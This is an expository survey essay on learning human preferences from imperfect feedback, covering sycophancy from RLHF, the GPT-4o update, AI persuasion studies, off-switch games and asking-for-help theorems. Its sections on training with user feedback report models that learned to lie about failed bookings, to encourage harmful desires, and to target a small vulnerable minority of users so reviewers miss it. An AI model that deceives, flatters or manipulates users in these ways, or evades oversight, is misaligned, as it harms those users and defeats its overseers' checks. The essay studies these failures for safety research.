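Sometimes people's choices change because they discover what they already prefer, as in Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone make such discoveries but cannot see the rewards the person receives. In their model, the true reward function stays fixed while the person gets better at pursuing it. One of their examples is a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers.

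How much the observer can learn depends on how the person improves. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero. In the simplest setting, where the situation never changes, the observer can predict well by assuming that the person's most recent choice is the best one. If the person's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the total regret of the observer's predictions is at most $1 + f(T)$. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, because for every method there is some learner on whom its total error grows in proportion to $T$. For example, if a user settles on thrillers, the observer can learn that thrillers are best, but not whether comedies are nearly as good or much worse.

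Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained a stronger result for people who choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. If the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each option. The observer must know in advance how strongly reward governs the person's choices, and must fix the sum of the rewards.

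The office robot needs the stronger result, because watching a manager settle into a good routine would not reveal how bad a lost stack is compared with an interruption.

Both results also require the true reward to stay fixed, as do guarantees that compare an agent with a fixed mentor. Suppose the manager says "keep" for five weeks and "clear" for the next five. A robot that assumes the manager is learning will trust the later answers. It should trust them if the manager discovered that nobody needed the papers, but not if the robot wore the manager down. The answers are the same in both cases, so the robot needs other evidence of why they changed.

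### Training language models on users' approval

Bob's AI system is theoretical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence people to get their approval. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

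| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking help | Not being told that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, after taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
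| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, but they don't all concern changing preferences. In the flight setting, the user wants the same thing throughout and gives a good rating only because the model hides a fact, so that setting tests the accuracy assumption. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, since the model leads users into an experience that raises their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this setting is unrealistic.

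They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. It identified them from cues in their background, and the result held when the background did not describe them as gullible. A reviewer who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing no such user. A benchmark with a single oracle cannot detect this behaviour, because it has no minority of users for an agent to find.

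Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (inappropriate agreement with the user) often showed no change, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

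No real users took part, partly because repeatedly exposing people to such a model would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions.

Later work explains how mild approval of agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that optimization increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers to a prompt have the same reward, which exceeds the reward of all correcting answers by $\Delta$. If the original model agrees with probability $p$, the trained model agrees with probability

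$$p_\beta = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives $\Delta = \log 1.5$ in the usual model of choice, and the original model agrees 30% of the time. The trained model agrees 39% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 76% when it is 5 and 96% when it is 10. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% when $\beta$ is 5, so a model that is confident of the facts is better protected. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty for agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

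Raters' preference for agreeable responses seems weaker and less uniform than the usual explanation of sycophancy implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. It was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but for false moral or interpersonal claims it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Optimizing for preferences like those in Chatbot Arena could therefore increase agreement with such claims, while optimizing for those in Community Alignment might slightly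 reduce it.

Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The profiles described invented people, and the effect is modest, but it matters for minimal oversight because remembering a person's views lets an agent ask fewer questions and may also make it more likely to agree with those views when they are wrong.

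### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which real users' approval favored a change that made a model worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

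OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and it notes that they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

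Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An oracle benchmark would have counted the users' approval as success. OpenAI overruled that approval within days, after watching how people used the model and reading their further feedback. The episode is good evidence against the authority assumption for quick ratings. It is weaker evidence about stability, because OpenAI did not report measuring whether the model changed what anyone wanted.

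OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer they liked at first, but not in Bob's case, where long-term satisfaction is what makes converting him worthwhile.

### How much conversation changes opinions

Controlled experiments show that conversation with an AI system can change people's beliefs, sometimes for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months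 later. Belief changed much less in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

This is Bob's case in reverse, and it shows that a ban on all influence would also prevent worthwhile influence. The participants changed their minds after hearing arguments about the evidence, which most people would consider legitimate persuasion. A fact-checker rated nearly all of the model's sampled claims as true.

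*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Its experiments covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by up to 27%.

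These studies measured beliefs and political attitudes over one conversation, so they don't show how much an assistant might change someone's goals over a year. New beliefs can still change what a person asks for. If a robot convinces a manager that nobody needs the old printouts, the manager will want them cleared even though their values haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change of reward, but current methods for learning rewards record only the new answer.

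### Shorter horizons, reflection and legitimate influence

One way to discourage influence is to train agents to care only about the next few steps. This rules out plans that take longer to carry out or to produce reward. An agent with a horizon of two steps would leave the usual Bob alone. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses trust later, and a short-sighted agent ignores the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate in conversations of only one or two turns. Allowing up to ten turns did not increase harm much, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. A short horizon also keeps the agent from planning ahead, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

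Designers could instead judge the agent by what the person would want on reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This handles regret well, since a user who reflects can reject flattery they gave a thumbs-up. But nobody can put a person in that ideal state and ask them, so the agent would have to estimate the answer from ordinary behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to that estimate. The answer may also depend on where the person starts. Bob might reach different conclusions if he reflects carefully as his usual self than if he does so as a conspiracy theorist, and a designer who counts only one of these reflections has already chosen between them.

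Standards of legitimate influence concern how the agent changes people. For example, designers could allow true and relevant evidence and forbid deception, threats and flattery. This rule separates Costello and colleagues' conversations from the lies about bookings. Comparing people's preferences before and after could not separate them. The rule is harder to apply to Williams and colleagues' subtler model, which asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The question might raise a true and relevant concern, but training had taught the model to ask it because a discouraged user doesn't notice a failed booking. Framing effects are similarly hard to judge because they don't require a false statement.

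People could also say in advance which kinds of influence they accept. Diana might authorize the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, whereas Bob has given no such permission for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model with reward functions that score preference changes directly. Advance instructions would settle many ordinary cases, but they give a person's earlier self authority over their later self, and Diana may have good reasons to withdraw her permission on a day when she is ill.

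OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can act well when instructions don't cover a situation. Instructions usually remain the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer, and a separate value of strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves.

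Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the new version is similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An assistant that had shown Bob conspiracy theories for a year would face such a case. Its memories would contain plenty of evidence that he wants more, and he would say so if asked.

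## Proofs about asking and deferring, with the oracle assumption removed

A proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those a benchmark would not sample. Researchers have proved theorems about when an agent should ask a person for help, when it should let a person stop it, and how a person could check its values. Each proof assumes at some step that the person behaves like an oracle. The theorem's implications for a real manager depend on how much of it still holds when that assumption is weakened.

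### When to stop asking

The best strategy in Krueger and colleagues' bandit problem is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query starts the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it. The value of an answer can therefore only fall, so if skipping one query was optimal, skipping all later ones is too.

The oracle assumption is in the words "the same information", which are accurate only if the rewards are stable. If the manager's wishes change over time, an earlier answer becomes less useful, and it can become worth asking again.

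Suppose that before each new desk there is a 5% chance that the manager reconsiders and settles on a wish afresh, with the original 70:30 odds. If the manager last said "clear" $k$ desks ago, the probability that clearing is still right is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.95^k$$

The robot should ask whenever this falls below its 95% threshold for acting alone, which happens four desks after the last answer. A "keep" also lasts only until the fourth desk, because by then there is a 13% chance that the robot is forgoing the +10. If the chance of change is one in a thousand per desk, a "clear" lasts longer, but the robot must still ask again within 183 desks. At any constant rate of change, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of desks, so the robot never stops needing to ask.

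A weaker rule still holds, which is that the robot should ask on a schedule that matches the rate of change. But the robot has to know that rate, and if it has stopped asking, it gets no answers that could correct a wrong estimate. The rate may also depend on the robot's work, as it did for the manager who got used to bare desks.

Krueger and colleagues also give advice that doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. An agent shouldn't use a query to learn the reward of an unavoidable situation, such as the opening position in chess, unless it can also learn something from the reply about situations it can avoid. The agent will pass through the unavoidable situation whatever the person replies.

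### Deferring to someone with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to maximize value for a person. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, for a value of $U$, or switch itself off, for a value of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

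A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is therefore

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

For the office robot at a single desk, these two quantities are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 20 = 6. The 7 is what the robot would give up by switching off, and the 6 is the average damage it would do by clearing without permission. Waiting avoids both, so it is worth 7, compared with 1 for acting and 0 for switching off. Since neither quantity can be negative, a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

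The proof needs a person whose decision always matches the sign of $U$. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed arbitrary error rates instead. If the manager refuses a good action with probability $p_+$ and approves a bad one with probability $p_-$, deferring is worth

$$7(1 - p_+) - 6p_-$$

When both rates equal $p$, this is $7 - 13p$. Acting alone is worth 1, so deferring is better only if $p$ is below 6/13, or about 46%. This limit is high, but it falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident or loses reward by asking.

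| Robot's confidence that clearing is right | Deferring pays if the error rate is below | The same, with a penalty of 1 for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 38% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | Never pays |
| 99% | 2% | Never pays |

If the manager is wrong one time in ten, the robot still does better by deferring when it is 70% confident. At 90% confidence, with the penalty included, it does slightly better by acting alone. The manager's errors lower the robot's threshold for acting alone from 95% to about 89%, so a less reliable manager has less control over the robot.

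A robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think not deferring is sometimes correct. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and mistaken about $U$ would also see no reason to defer to a competent adult.

The 46% limit also assumes that the manager is equally likely to make either kind of error. If the robot's wording always wins approval, the manager is wrong only 30% of the time, because clearing is right 70% of the time. That is below the limit, so deferring should be better than acting without asking. But with $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, deferring is worth 7 - 6 = 1, the same as acting without asking. More generally, if the person approves with the same probability whatever the action is worth, deferring never beats the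 better of acting and switching off.

A robot that understood this would see no benefit in asking with that wording, but one that trusted the manager's yes would keep asking, expecting 7 and earning 1. The trusting robot would also pass any test that checked only whether it waits for permission.

Random noise is less damaging if it has the right form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a person whose probability of allowing the action, $\pi(U)$, rises smoothly with its value, so that most errors concern unimportant choices. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

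$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which approval rises with value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a person whose approval depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose on average if the person overruled it at random.

When $\mu$ is 0, the second term vanishes and deferring is best at every finite level of this noise. The robot's own estimate favors neither acting nor switching off, so even a weak signal helps. The office robot is in this position when its confidence is two-thirds, where acting and switching off are both worth 0. In that case, deferring is best for any $p$ below one half.

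The assumption that people make their mistakes on unimportant choices is doubtful, though. In Ghafouri and colleagues' re-analysis of harm ratings, annotators were least consistent about the most dangerous prompts.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty defers more but also ignores things it has good reason to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

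### Later versions of the off-switch game

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a step in which the robot learns from the person's choices. The person first reports a set of comparisons, some of them noisy, and the robot uses them to estimate how good a proposed action is. Benavoli et al. proved that a robot will defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is no longer enough, because the robot must also expect the person's decision to be better than its own.

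Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people who each reported 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. If messages are penalized, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for communicating with them, but oracle benchmarks do.

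Benavoli and colleagues also weakened the existence assumption. In one version, the person can't tell two options apart when their values are close, so they select both. Deferring then has a set of possible values instead of one. Under a cautious rule, the robot defers only if the lowest value in the set is at least as good as deciding alone. Under a permissive rule, only the highest value has to be. The same robot and person can therefore produce different behaviour depending on which rule the designers choose.

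If a person who makes no errors has several competing utility functions, deferring to them is still never clearly worse than the alternatives. But the robot may find that no option is clearly better either, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose in that case.

One response is to separate the instruction to stop from the evidence about what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds a shutdown instruction to every option in such a game and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of all other preferences. Even a manager with no settled view about filing could then give a clear instruction to stop, but the robot would still rely on the manager to notice when stopping was necessary.

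In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask. The original off-switch game is a special case with one decision and a person who always checks the request. The AI defers because it has learned that deferring is rewarded in risky situations, so it no longer needs built-in uncertainty about the person's values. But it still needs a source for the rewards that teach it when to ask. If those rewards reflect hasty approval, the AI could learn to ask at the wrong times.

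### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

Even a person who makes no errors can give a worse answer than an oracle, because an oracle knows every relevant fact. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that advantage and kept everything else. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

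| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. Running it is worth -1 on average to a user with version 1.0, who should refuse, and +2 on average to a user with version 2.0, who should approve. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, which is the best the pair can do. So even when the user is rational and has fixed wishes, the assistant can serve those wishes better by sometimes not asking.

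The original proof fails here because a refusal no longer means the action is bad. On version 1.0, the user refuses legacy code that would have earned +3 because they can't distinguish it from modern code that would crash the computer. An oracle would have approved the legacy code.

Part of the theorem still holds without the oracle assumption. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is among the best strategies if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, even if the person doesn't know everything. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, never deferring is among the best strategies.

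Between these extremes, simple remedies can make the assistant defer less often. Giving the person more information can have this effect, even though it never lowers the best achievable payoff. Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. A designer who measures progress by how often the assistant asks could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

If the assistant told the user which kind of code it has, the user would approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the person can safely make every decision if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, but their proof assumes that the person takes in the message perfectly. A real manager reads a short summary, and the agent has to choose its wording. As in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording of even an accurate description can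 change the decision.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. If the assistant can send only a brief message, the best strategy may use the decision to ask as a signal in itself. This works only if both sides have learned what the signal means, which is hard to assume when a manager hears from the assistant only once a month.

### Learning from a mentor without seeing rewards

The off-switch game involves a single decision. Over many decisions, an agent can learn from its mistakes only if it can recover from them. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to no reward forever, an agent that learns by trying things cannot safely find out which is which.

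In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) gave the agent a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which assigns an action to every situation and may be imperfect. In each round $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks for help. When it asks, the mentor shows it the action $\pi^m(x_t)$, and the agent takes that action.

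The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of these probabilities, and regret is how far the agent's product falls short of the mentor's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A small risk in every round lowers the product of the safety probabilities much more than their average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows.

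To ask less often, the agent must apply old answers to new situations. The local generalization assumption says that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Using the mentor's action for $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of safety by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous one. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one of them.

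For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question. The agent therefore has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with a survival chance of about 1 in 77,000.

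The positive theorem adds a limit on how complicated the mentor can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in ordinary problems where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.
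- Before following a candidate policy, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for similar situations limits the loss from each one. Together they bring both total regret and the rate of asking to zero in the long run.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ rounds is $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, this comes to 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. These are upper bounds, so an agent might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee minimal oversight on any practical timescale.

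*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward, in worlds where an action can make some situations permanently unreachable. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero.

### When the mentor is inconsistent

The agents in both papers learn only from the mentor's actions and never see a payoff. The 2024 guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and nobody has to write down or report a reward. This is an advance over oracle benchmarks because the mentor could be someone who knows what to do but can't say how good it is.

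Requiring a fixed mentor brings back the oracle assumption. The mentor must give the same action whenever the same situation occurs, so that one policy in the agent's class matches every answer, a condition called realizability. Under this condition, the number of prediction mistakes can grow as slowly as $\log T$. General methods that don't need realizability typically have error bounds that grow like $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The 2025 paper notes that these general bounds are too weak for its main theorem.

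The result can still hold when the proof no longer applies. Suppose an agent meets the same situation 1,000 times, and the mentor picks the wrong action in a random 1% of rounds. Each wrong action carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Acting alone, the mentor would have a 90% chance of surviving every round. An agent that asks once and reuses the answer has a 99% chance of copying the safe action and surviving every round, so it does better than its mentor on average. In the other 1% of cases, it repeats the mentor's mistake every time and almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

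A mentor who changes their answer for a good reason is a bigger problem. Suppose the safe action switches halfway through and the mentor switches with it. The mentor is certain to survive, while an agent that keeps using the first answer has a 0.7% chance of surviving. The agent can't detect the change because the description of the situation stays the same. Adding the cause of the change to the description would make the mentor's policy fixed again, but each added dimension raises the bound on the number of questions. The designers would also have to know the cause in advance.

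Some guarantees allow an erratic mentor. The 2025 paper describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the mentor need only avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of choosing the best action. The agent can then eventually do as well as the best policy, not just as well as the mentor. The result requires a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses about the world. It also assumes that the mentor never acts unsafely, which excludes the kind of error that matters most.

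Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 theorem by Liaw and Plaut that needs no mentor. The agent has a trained policy and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, which always earns 0. It tries the trained policy in situations close to its training and gradually widens that range. Its average reward approaches that of the best policy if situations arrive independently from the same distribution and the reward changes smoothly between them. But the agent learns from the rewards it receives when it acts, so the theorem again depends on a reliable reward signal.

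Recognizing unfamiliar situations is hard even with a perfect mentor. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level ignores the coin when it is elsewhere. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better in these experiments than asking for help at random.

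### A driver's test for values

People could also reduce oversight by testing an agent's values before deployment. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driver's test, in which a person asks the robot a few questions and then passes or fails it. A robot passes an exact test only if everything it might do is optimal under the person's reward function.

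They first considered a person with explicit values, who can write the reward function down. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share, and the robot acts optimally for some weights $w'$ of its own. Whenever action $a$ is best in some situation and action $b$ is not, the person can write an inequality

$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

where $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are the total features the person expects after each action. A robot whose weights satisfy every inequality is aligned, and many inequalities follow from others, so the person can leave those out. In a small gridworld with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions are enough. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to wandering on the ground, and crossing the ground to entering the water.

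Brown and colleagues also proved that two questions are enough to check a robot's alignment, up to a chosen margin of error, in every environment with the same situations and reward function. The person must be able to build special test environments and see the robot's complete policy in each. The number of such tests needed to learn a robot's reward function to a given precision grows with the size of the world, so checking alignment can take far fewer.

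They also proved that if the person can only watch which actions the robot takes, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action will pass ten checks in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

Most people have only implicit values, meaning they can compare examples but can't write down the reward. For them, Brown and colleagues' method builds the test from their comparisons. In a driving simulation where a program stood in for the person, the best tests classified robots correctly 100% of the time, and one of these kept only six of 100 comparisons. In an initial pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was correct 72% of the time, which gives only a rough idea of the gap between the program and real people.

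A short test is especially sensitive to mistakes in its answer key. If each of six answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 47% chance that at least one is wrong, and a perfectly aligned robot would then fail. The 94 discarded comparisons were redundant only if all the answers were accurate. Keeping some of them would help catch random errors.

Systematic errors are harder to catch, because a robot that had learned the person's mistakes would pass a test built from the same kind of questions, and one that had learned what the person wanted would fail it.

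Circular preferences produce a different failure. No set of weights can satisfy every comparison in a circle, so every robot fails. The designers can at least infer that something is wrong with the answer key, but not which comparison to drop.

### From ideal helpers to worse ones

These results suggest that an impossibility result proved with an ideal helper still holds with a worse one, but a guarantee may not.

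The impossibility part has a simple proof. Suppose a method works with a manager who gives a wrong answer one time in ten. An agent with a perfect oracle could use the same method by reversing one in ten of the oracle's answers. It could also imitate a manager who is misled by a particular wording, by reversing every answer to questions worded that way. The agent can therefore achieve with the oracle anything it could achieve with the less reliable manager, so anything impossible with the oracle is also impossible with that manager.

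In Krueger and colleagues' setting, regret therefore still grows at least as fast as $n^{2/3}$ in the worst case when the answers contain errors. This argument works because an agent can deliberately spoil good answers. It doesn't extend to guarantees, because the agent can't repair bad answers that it doesn't recognize.

The argument depends on two conditions, both of which can fail: the worse helper must know nothing that the ideal one leaves out, and the standard for success must stay the same.

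A person may give less accurate answers than an oracle but answer a more useful question. In the earlier choice between an action that gives high reward forever and one that gives none, an oracle that reports only the reward of the action just taken comes too late to help, so the agent has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A mentor who advises in advance and is right 90% of the time raises that chance to 90%. The impossibility result for a perfect reward oracle therefore doesn't extend to a fallible adviser. Similarly, training simulated robots on contractors' answers sometimes worked better than training them on the true reward, because the answers contained hints that the reward didn't.

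When researchers measure regret against the mentor, the standard for the agent depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, an agent that does the same has almost no regret. The impossibility theorem for agents that rarely ask then doesn't hold for this mentor, and the guarantee holds trivially without making anyone safer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 paper and suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

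The rule also covers only the best payoff an agent can achieve. In the file-deletion game and its variants, making the person better informed can never lower that payoff, but the assistant may defer to them less. So a proof that some agent won't defer to a well-informed manager doesn't imply that it won't defer to a poorly informed one.

Some guarantees still hold when the helper is less reliable than an oracle. A robot that leans toward neither option gains from any free answer that is more accurate than a coin toss, and an assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't can always defer to a rational person. In both cases, the agent gives up little or no useful judgment of its own by listening.

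All of this assumes that the person has a reward function, even if they report it badly. If the manager's preferences are circular, or if it's unclear which of them should count because the agent can change them, regret against the best policy has no single meaning. A theorem that an agent can or can't come close to that policy is then neither true nor false of this manager.
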